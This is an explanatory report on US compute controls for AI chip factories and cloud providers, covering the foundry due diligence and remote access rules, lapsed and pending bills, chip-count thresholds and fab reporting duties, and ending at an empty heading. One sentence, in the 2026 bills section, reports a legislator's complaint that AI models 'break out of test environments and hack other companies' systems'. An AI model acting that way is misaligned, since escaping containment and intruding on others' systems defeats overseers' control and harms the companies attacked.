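# Registration, inspection and security requirements proposed for AI chip factories and large cloud providers

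## What is proposed, by whom, and what is already law

Compute controls are rules that regulate artificial intelligence by controlling who may make, own, sell or rent large amounts of computing power. "Compute" means the processing that trains and runs AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Most AI regulation applies to the companies that build models, but compute controls apply to the suppliers those companies depend on. These suppliers are the fabs (or foundries) that make AI chips on silicon wafers, and the hyperscale cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that fill very large data centres with chips and rent them out. Their proposed duties include registering sites, reporting what they make or hold, checking customers, signing statements about security and letting inspectors in.

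No single law contains all the registration, inspection and security requirements proposed for AI chip factories and large cloud providers. Two American export rules already impose obligations on chip factories and data centres, and both exist mainly to keep advanced chips and computing away from China. Everything else is a bill before Congress, a proposal that was never adopted, or a research paper.

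### Why fabs and clouds

AI chips are harder to copy and hide than trained AI models. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours and carry out on a drive, and an observer can't tell from looking at an office building whether the people inside are training one.

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them, including Nvidia's. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A handful of cloud providers and AI companies own most of the large clusters of AI chips. A regulator who wanted to reach most of the world's frontier compute could therefore start with a short list of companies.

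Large AI data centers and chip factories are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit for counting computing power, draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and supplying that much power takes substations, permits and the power company's cooperation. A leading-edge chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build.

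AI chips are also easy to count. An H100 die measures about eight square centimetres, so a standard 30-centimetre wafer holds roughly sixty. A million would take about 17,000 wafers, before allowing for defects. Chip manufacturers already track how many wafers they produce because they sell them.

Chip factories and cloud providers also keep records that the model developer does not control. If a developer trains a model above a legal threshold without reporting it, its cloud provider would know, or could work it out from the bill. A regime that relies only on developers to identify themselves lacks this check.

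A chip count measures computing capacity but only roughly indicates how it is used, since the same cluster can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, so a threshold that catches every important cluster this year will miss some later. Millions of chips are already in circulation. The concentration of chip production may not last either. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, warned in 2025 that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on US chips, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. If Sacks is right, controls on TSMC's customers will become less effective every year. Despite these limits, chips are easier to count than algorithms or people, and large clusters are harder to hide because they need so much electricity.

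Most of the rules described here are American, but the most important fabs are in Taiwan and South Korea. US export law can still apply to their chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets that test.

### One chip, from design to rental

Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 but owns no fab, so it sends the finished design files to TSMC. Under current rules, the designer's main role is to be vetted by someone else.

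TSMC prints the pattern onto wafers layer by layer, which takes months. The foundry due diligence rule applies at this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued it in January 2025. The fab must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless the designer has approved or authorised status, or the fab can rebut the presumption some other way. The presumption is true of an H100, so the rule matters when an unfamiliar designer describes its chip as something less sensitive. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

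The next step is packaging, which means joining the bare silicon to its memory, sealing it and testing it. TSMC does some of this itself, and outsourced packaging and test companies (OSATs) do the rest. The same due diligence rule applies to OSATs, which provides a second check on designers who have deceived the fab.

A server maker then mounts the chip on a board, usually with seven others, and somebody sells the finished machine. Ordinary export licensing applies at this stage because the goods may now cross a border to their user. S.5616, a 2024 Senate bill that lapsed, would also have required sellers of AI chips to run know-your-customer checks at this stage, verifying who foreign buyers are and who owns them.

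Most of the proposals concern data centres. S.5616 would have required the owner of a data centre to report it to the government. A September 2024 BIS proposal would have required reports on the largest computing clusters. Since November 2026, the remote access rule has governed chips that go into data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries.

A cloud customer might rent ten thousand chips for three months without ever handling them. A January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The 2026 bills would cover a customer that trains a frontier model but, from the descriptions available, not the chip factory, the packaging company or the cloud provider.

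### What is in force, and what is not

| Measure | Date | Issuer | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry due diligence rule | January 2025, narrowed November 2026 | BIS | Fabs, packaging and test companies | In force |
| Remote access rule | 19 November 2026 | BIS | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips for data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau; data centres already serving them | In force as an interim final rule; comments open to 19 January 2027 |
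| Cloud know-your-customer proposal | January 2024 | Commerce Department | US cloud providers with foreign customers | Dormant; never made final |
| BIS reporting proposal | 9 September 2024 | BIS | Developers of the most powerful models and computing clusters | Dormant; never made final |
| S.5616 | 19 December 2024 | Sen. Romney and four co-sponsors | Data-centre owners, chip sellers, cloud providers, model developers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
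| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | BIS | Exporters of AI chips and some model weights, worldwide | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly rescinded November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, original (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte, Trahan and others | Model developers and their auditors | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Late 2026 | Rep. Trahan | Model developers | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November 2026, then a draft | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Model developers | Discussion draft |
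| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | Sen. Schiff | Model developers | Pending |
| AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | 2025–2026 | Members of both parties | Sellers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and the officials who license them | Pending |
| Proposed international agreements | Various | Researchers | Governments, and through them fabs and data centres | Research only |

The remote access rule is the newest item and has the most unusual design. Before November 2026, a company that could not buy controlled chips could try to rent them in a third country, because export law governs goods that change hands and a cloud rental moves no goods. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as closing that route, and adds that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. The rule applies to the chip itself, so anyone who exports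 or transfers one needs a licence if they know it will sit in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in, or with a parent in, an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also covers data centres that switch to such customers later. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November, so until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

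That leaves a legal question open, and the rule also makes claims about the status of older rental arrangements that Morrison Foerster call significant but contestable. Some members of Congress would rather settle the matter by statute. Akin Gump reported in *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* that Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden offered the Remote Access Security Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill in 2025. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government control remote access to chips even when no chip changes hands.

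The same November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last weeks. The Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide, tiered licensing scheme for AI chips, with security conditions for some foreign data centres. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme and promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission keeps some parts. The most important of these for a fab in Taiwan is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

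Both 2024 Commerce proposals addressed subjects other than China's access to chips. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS presented the September proposal as a survey of the defence industrial base, following a pilot survey earlier that year. Companies would have told the government about their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). The reports would have covered American companies working for American customers, which no export rule does.

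The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), a U.S. Senate bill, came closest to putting the duties in one place. Mitt Romney introduced it with two Democrats and two Republicans or independents fifteen days before that Congress ended, so it had no chance of passing, as its sponsors must have known. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million to carry out the Act. Owners of large data centres would have reported to that office. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have followed its standards for checking foreign customers and reported on how they did so. Fines would have run up to $1 million a day.

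Most of the bill was about models. Its office could forbid the release of a dangerous model, and anyone who knowingly released it anyway faced up to ten years in prison. Data-centre owners had to report only the site's location and their own name. Its cybersecurity standards applied to model developers, not data centres. The bill had no programme of site inspections and no register of fabs. A foundry that makes chips to someone else's design might not have counted as a "seller" of them.

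Fuller proposals are found only in research papers. Researchers have sketched international agreements in which governments would declare their fabs and large data centres, track chips between them, and admit foreign inspectors under managed access, which lets an inspector check one fact without seeing the site's unrelated secrets. No government has adopted such an agreement. Most of the mechanisms that people picture when they hear "compute controls" come from this research rather than from law.

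### The bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

What would they ask of a fab or a cloud provider? On the published descriptions, nothing, unless the company also develops frontier models.

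The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, all "from frontier labs". The discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to keep within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Chips are the most obvious input, so a regulator could cap a developer's compute. The cap would bind the developer, and the government would need some way to check compliance. A facility rule could provide this by requiring cloud providers to report what the developer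 rents, but published accounts of the bill describe no such rule. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would check developers' safety work. Hashim and colleagues see the licensing system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice.

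Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on the same kind of organisation and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 predecessor had a fuller public explanation, the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office. Under that version, large developers would have to register, publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual audits, and the very largest would also have to retain a verification organisation. The summary lists no duty for a chip factory, a packager or a data-centre operator as such. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that this version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and is still pending. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, has not formally joined the revision.

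Statutory definitions can include details that a summary omits, so a cloud provider's lawyers would want to check exactly who counts as a "developer" and what counts as an "input" before concluding that a bill doesn't cover the company. Several hyperscale providers are also frontier developers. Google, for example, rents out chips and trains Gemini on them, so all three bills would presumably apply to it as a developer.

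Other bills from the same period mention data centres only briefly. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an earlier and much broader discussion draft, would have the Government Accountability Office study how well companies protect model weights and review liquid cooling, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Both provisions assign work to the government rather than to companies. A Senate bill, S.5054, would require data centres to disclose information, but it concerns tax breaks. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, gives the bill's name as the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act.

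Legislators, including those in the states, have shifted their focus from facilities to developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds signs of a consensus around making developers write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have made operators of large computing clusters vet their customers. SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out that requirement. Recent events have encouraged this shift. When Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, the complaint was that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", a problem attributed to developers rather than to the facilities that host their models.

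### Who wants these rules, and who does not

Some supporters want the government to be able to monitor AI development, and perhaps to slow it down. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the September 2024 proposal would help the government keep pace with the technology. The sponsors of S.5616 were worried about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The SAFE AI Act is also meant to limit how fast AI develops. For these supporters, data centres in the United States matter as much as those abroad, and arguably more, since the most advanced American developers use American sites. They need domestic rules, and so far they have none that cover facilities.

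Supporters concerned about China have had much more success. They want to keep chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing out of Chinese hands, and their efforts produced both rules now in force. They have support from both parties in Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would put existing limits on sales of the best chips into statute, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs it. By July it looked set to be added to the Senate's defence bill alongside the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks's site. Some supporters would go further. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that one critic, McGuire, considers a ban on exporting any AI chips to China the only sensible policy.

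A July 2026 proposal described by the office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) would affect chip factories indirectly. Before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales will not divert the world's foundry capacity or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. To do so, it would almost certainly need to ask foundries about their capacity.

These two groups can support the same bill but want different things from it. Customer checks at cloud providers serve both. A register of domestic data centres does little to address chip smuggling to China, and people worried about American AI laboratories gain little from a ban on Chinese customers.

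Opponents mostly warn of lost sales. They objected most clearly to the GAIN AI Act of 2025, a bill from Banks that would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would hold back even older chips that posed no threat to national security. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, arguing that American companies should sell widely, especially to allies, or risk losing the race. The bill passed the Senate but was left out of the final defence bill. The same administration later issued the remote access rule, so the White House has opposed restrictions on selling chips but supported restrictions on renting them out.

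Cost is a less prominent objection. Under the remote access rule, for example, Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers from embargoed countries from the rest, which would be costly for a business built on pooling its machines. Another concern is leaks. A foundry holds its customers' designs and a cloud provider holds their data, so a government file on either would be worth stealing. S.5616 addressed this risk by directing the new office to write procedures for protecting the proprietary information it received.

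Industry is also divided. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act, while Microsoft, which buys them, supported it, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). A company's view of compute controls tends to depend on which part of the supply chain they would restrict, and a cloud provider that welcomes a rule about who gets chips first may not welcome one that subjects its own facilities to inspection.

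## Working out whether a factory or data centre is covered

To find out whether a rule covers a data centre, its operator has to convert the centre's chips into a single number and compare it with the rule's threshold. These thresholds range from the equivalent of 16 H100s to at least 50,000. Whether a chip factory is covered depends on what it makes and for whom, not on how much it makes.

### Total processing performance

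US export controls measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. These steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula doubles the figure because each step contains two operations. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number the chip multiplies.

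Chip makers usually publish operations per second with the doubling already done, so an operator only has to multiply by the bit length. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits it does about 989 trillion, which gives 15,824, with the difference due to rounding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the 16-bit figure to define one H100-equivalent in its draft treaty.

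The two answers match because a chip can typically do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Without the bit length in the formula, a seller could halve a chip's apparent power by quoting its speed in a different format. The formula also excludes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, which Nvidia uses to advertise the H100 at nearly double its ordinary speed.

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 data-centre chip, performs about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the company's published figures. This gives it a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times that of an H100. The strictest US export category for data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their silicon area, so both chips are well above the thresholds.

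### The thresholds in chips

| Measure | Threshold | In H100s | In Rubin chips | What the operator adds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents (253,184 TPP), or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory | 16 | 2 | Chips in one place or on one network |
| Remote access rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP | About 760 | About 86 | Compute supplied to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
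| S.5616 | 10^20 operations per second | About 50,000 at 8 bits, 100,000 at 16 | About 5,700 at 8 bits | Machines in one place |
| September 2024 BIS proposal | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | About 50,000 at 8 bits, 100,000 at 16 | About 5,700 at 8 bits | Machines joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second |

S.5616 and the BIS proposal don't specify a bit length for the operations they count, so the number of H100s needed to reach a threshold can differ by a factor of two depending on which bit length is used. Both refer to a theoretical maximum, so the H100's 8-bit speed, which is higher, is probably the right one to use.

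Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Norway with 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a firm whose parent is in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen firm's share comes to 15.8 million TPP, which puts the site over the remote access threshold. If the firm rented only 700 chips, the site would fall below that threshold. The site as a whole is at 250 times the limit in the draft agreement. But its 4,000 chips together do only about 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, which is 8% of the threshold in S.5616 and the BIS proposal, so the company would have had nothing to report under either.

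Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a site of any size in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, however few they send, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the risk of diversion as the reason.

DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, helps show how much AI someone could train just below each threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is fairly normal, 760 H100s would need about five months to do that much work at 16 bits. A cluster at 10^20 operations per second would need a little over a day, and 16 H100s would need twenty years.

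These figures suggest that the thresholds suit their different purposes. BIS wanted to cover enough computing power to train or run advanced models, and being able to train DeepSeek-R1 in five months roughly fits that description. S.5616 and the BIS proposal target the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a cluster at their threshold could train one in a month. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues wanted it to be impractically slow to break that ban using unmonitored chips. They also wanted to avoid affecting ordinary people, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

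### One site or several

An operator with more than one building has to know which machines to add together. S.5616 counts machines that are "physically co-located". Two campuses on opposite sides of a city, each with 30,000 H100s, would each be under its threshold when measured at 8-bit precision, although together they would be over it. The bill also mentions networking above 100 gigabits per second, but the wording is "including those connected" at that speed, so it is unclear whether a site with a slower network would be exempt.

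The BIS proposal dealt with this better. As the law firm WSGR explains, it counted machines "transitively connected" by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. If building A has such a link to building B, and B has one to C, all three count as one cluster, even if A and C have no direct link. The draft agreement sets a much lower threshold of 25 gigabits per second between machines. It uses that figure because it is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre, and it includes the memory limit to stop people from spreading a banned training run over many small groups of chips.

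A provider can reach the remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", for which the rule specifies no link speed. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description also fits how a hyperscale cloud normally works. A provider with 100 H100s rented to Chinese companies at each of eight sites could therefore exceed the threshold, even though no single site would come close.

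Broad definitions like this one exist because developers can train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run. They expect this mainly where an international agreement bans large runs, since a developer that didn't need to hide a run would find it easier to use a few big sites. Under such a ban, inspectors might have to monitor even quite small data centres. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding buildings, because a chip, once counted, stays on record wherever it is moved.

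### Capacity or customers

S.5616 and the BIS proposal both measure a cluster's maximum computing speed. An operator can work that out from its purchase orders, and it doesn't change when a customer leaves. The BIS proposal would have applied even before the chips arrived, because it covered American companies that planned to acquire a large enough cluster within six months. The drawback is that a cluster's purpose doesn't affect whether it is covered.

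Under the remote access rule, coverage depends on what a data centre supplies to particular customers, so it can change with every contract. It can also change without a new contract, for example if a Chinese company buys a customer's parent company. This calculation is new to cloud operators, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

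It is unclear whether the new total combines computing supplied to different customers. Wiley's account refers to computing supplied to "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each, a careful operator would assume that the data centre is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to raise how the total is calculated in its comments to BIS.

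TPP is also a measure of speed, which makes it an odd way to measure a rental because it ignores how long the rental lasts. On a plain reading, a customer who rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, but one who rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets more than 300 times as much computing.

The rule makes one exception based on what the customer does with the chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese social media company could presumably rent several thousand chips for its video feed without triggering the rule, as long as the data centre could be confident that the chips were used for nothing else.

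### Tests for a chip factory

No American measure sets a capacity threshold for fabs. Coverage under the foundry due diligence rule depends on the chip design, so the rule may apply to one production line in a fab and not to another.

The first thing to check for a chip factory is its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology it uses. The rule covers logic chips, which perform calculations, made at 16/14 nanometres or below. Holland & Knight (2024) note that the export rules' definition of an advanced logic chip also includes any design with nonplanar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. This second criterion is useful because node names are now more like brand names than measurements. A factory that makes only older, flat-transistor chips for cars is not covered and needs no further checks.

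If the chip is advanced and its designer is not approved or authorised, it is presumed to be a controlled AI chip, and its transistor count matters. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the limit at around 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. The earlier marker was 50 billion transistors with such memory. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, so it is well over the limit.

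Transistor count is useful even though the law already has TPP, because a fab can estimate it from the area of the silicon and the density of its own process. The fab can't easily check a chip's speed, and it used to rely on the designer's word. CSIS notes that TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei, and says Chinese companies could get controlled chips by misstating the chips' classification to the fab.

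The physical tests are harder to cheat, but they also catch many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres, such as Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. Apple can vouch for its own chips if it has the right status, but a start-up with a large networking chip may find it harder to get its chip cleared. CSIS warns that a fab could lose permission to export even a chip that performs below the controlled level if nobody reliable will attest to its performance.

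The draft international agreement would cover many more chips. It defines advanced chips as anything made at 28 nanometres or below, a generation that entered production around 2011 and is still used in cars and routers. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, which is why their agreement relies on the total power of a cluster.

### Do the thresholds age?

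Critics of compute thresholds say that they go out of date, and they are right, for two reasons that pull against each other.

As chips get faster, a fixed threshold covers more sites. In 2024 BIS expected its proposal to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well funded, according to WSGR. At 8 bits, it would now take about 5,700 Rubin chips to reach the threshold. Rubin chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, at about 35,000 trillion operations a second, and if those operations count, fewer than 3,000 chips are enough. The company in Norway could then cross the threshold just by replacing its 4,000 H100s with Rubin chips one for one. TPP avoids the 4-bit problem because it multiplies by the bit length, but a fixed TPP threshold still takes fewer chips to reach as they get faster. The remote access threshold equalled 760 of the leading chips of 2023 and equals 86 of this year's,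 or a little more than one rack.

Better algorithms, meanwhile, let developers do dangerous work with less compute than the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect, which is one reason they set the limit below what DeepSeek-R1 used. A threshold that is never updated can therefore become both too strict and too lax, covering ordinary businesses whose chips have got faster while missing a developer who uses better algorithms on a small cluster.

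The thresholds can be revised, but it is easy to draft the revision process badly. S.5616 would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years, but only to the definition of a covered model. The data-centre figure would have stayed at 10^20 until Congress passed another law. BIS can amend its thresholds by regulation, which is much quicker, and the 2024 proposal expressly left its technical criteria open to updates. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could each veto a change.

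A revised threshold won't necessarily track risk. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of some chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and it names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, which strongly suggests that the limit was set to include it.

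The AI Diffusion Rule capped exports to most countries at 790,000,000 TPP each, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that officials had written it without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. Consultation would probably have produced a better cap, though the companies that know most about chip sales also have the most to gain from a high one.

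Others would replace the numerical thresholds with capability tests, so that the law covers models based on what they can do. This is the better test for models, because training compute is only sometimes a good proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart expect that regulators may eventually have to consider how developers refine and run their models as well as the initial training. They use a compute threshold partly because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write something better, and they say the science of testing models is still in its early stages.

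Capability tests can't show in advance whether a data centre is covered, however, because there is no model to test until somebody trains one there. By then it is too late to ask the operator to report the cluster beforehand. The operator may also not know what its customers' models can do. It does know how many chips it has, so a facility rule will need a numerical threshold, and officials will need the power to change it faster than Nvidia releases new chips.

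## What a chip factory would register and report

The US foundry due diligence rule requires a factory that makes advanced logic chips to establish who designed each chip and, for some designers, to report to BIS every three months. The rule is the closest thing now in force to the production registers that researchers have proposed, though US export law does not require chip factories to register.

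### What fabs already do

Before 2025, fabs often could not check a customer's description of its chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract might forbid a fab to analyse the customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS had also concluded that designs with fewer than 50 billion transistors, its old warning level, could be powerful enough to need a licence.

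A fab must follow the licensing rules for AI chips whenever it makes an advanced logic chip, whatever the customer calls the chip, unless it can overcome the rule's presumption that they apply. The January 2025 rule gave fabs three ways to do so.

A chip designer can have approved or authorised status. An approved designer is a company that US agencies have vetted and placed on a public list. The original list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. Authorised status is temporary and needs no advance vetting. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two BIS lists of close partners, can't have a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and must give the fab the information that the fab passes on to BIS.

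The other two ways depend on who packages the chip. A fab that does its own packaging outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau can sign an attestation, a statement for which it is legally responsible, that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can sign the same statement, and the original list had 24 of those. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule's explanatory text gives no figure for 2028.)

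The company signs the attestation based on the estimated number of transistors in all the advanced dies, or pieces of silicon, in the package. On a process that fits 91 million transistors into each square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27.3 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of them in one package count as 54.6 billion, which is over it. A fab that ships bare dies can't know how many will go into each package, so whoever does the packaging has to sign the attestation.

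The rule's closest equivalent to registration is the application for approved status, which the designer or packager submits rather than the fab. The applicant describes its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, lists the advanced chips it expects to handle, with their specifications and uses, and explains how it keeps records. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a certification. The company also agrees to compliance visits by US officials and must report important changes promptly. An interagency committee decides on the application and can later suspend or revoke the status.

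For an authorised designer, the fab completes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are basic checks for shell companies, such as whether the customer lacks a website or has an invalid address. Others cover the customer's ownership, whether its managers overlap with those of blacklisted companies, and whether its orders are too large for a company of its size. Each "yes" is a warning sign, and the fab must explain how it resolved the concern before going ahead.

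The fab sends this form to BIS with a quarterly report that lists the designer, the products and the quantity of controlled chips sold. Reports for the latest period, which ended on 31 October 2026, were due at the end of November. The fab keeps its records for five years.

These reports leave out most AI chips. They cover controlled chips made for authorised designers, but a fab doesn't have to include sales to approved designers. Nvidia, AMD and Google are all approved, so even with every report, BIS couldn't calculate how many AI chips TSMC made that quarter. The reports also omit how many wafers the fab started, how many dies failed and how many it holds in stock. BIS designed the reports to monitor less familiar customers, and they suit that purpose, but they would be a poor basis for counting the world's AI chips.

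### What changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) always intended authorised status to be temporary. The status was due to become much harder to get after 13 April 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days. One that applies on 31 December would keep the status until the end of June 2027. BIS said the extension would give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications, and it expected about 20 more approved designers as a result.

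The November 2026 rule made a bigger change, which 이 (2026) describes in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Fabs and approved packagers can no longer use their transistor attestations for a designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country on BIS's national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo lists. They also can't use them for designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. All these designers can now rely only on approved or authorised status.

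Three start-ups that each design a networking chip with 25 billion transistors can face different requirements. A German start-up is unaffected because the fab can still attest to the transistor count. A Singaporean one with no Chinese parent has to apply for approved status because Singapore isn't among the places whose designers can be authorised. A Shanghai company can be neither authorised nor approved, so the presumption stands and the fab needs a licence. Until November, the Shanghai company's chip could have gone ahead on a packager's signature, and in 2025 CSIS advised Chinese designers to use approved packagers outside China for this purpose.

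BIS wanted to stop a scheme in which Chinese investors would set up a front company in South-East Asia, split an AI chip into pieces that each fell below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese fab make them. The packager's attestation should in theory catch this, because it covers everything in the finished package. But that works only if the packager sees the whole product, and a determined buyer could combine the pieces later at a company that isn't on any list.

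The November rule also dropped the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, so the presumption matters most for designers in countries where a licence is still required. BIS took the attestations away from those designers. This makes the rule simpler for a fab with mostly American, European and Taiwanese customers and much stricter for everyone else. Approved or authorised status can still matter to a European designer that wants to send powerful chips to Malaysia for packaging. Sending them there now requires a licence, and the exception for manufacturing abroad, as BIS wrote it in 2025, covers these chips only if an approved or authorised company designed them.

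The change took effect almost at once. Morrison Foerster note a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way, but this seems unlikely to help a fab with half-finished wafers. A fab that started a batch for a Singaporean designer in September could finish it in December and then need a licence to deliver it.

### The Sophgo case

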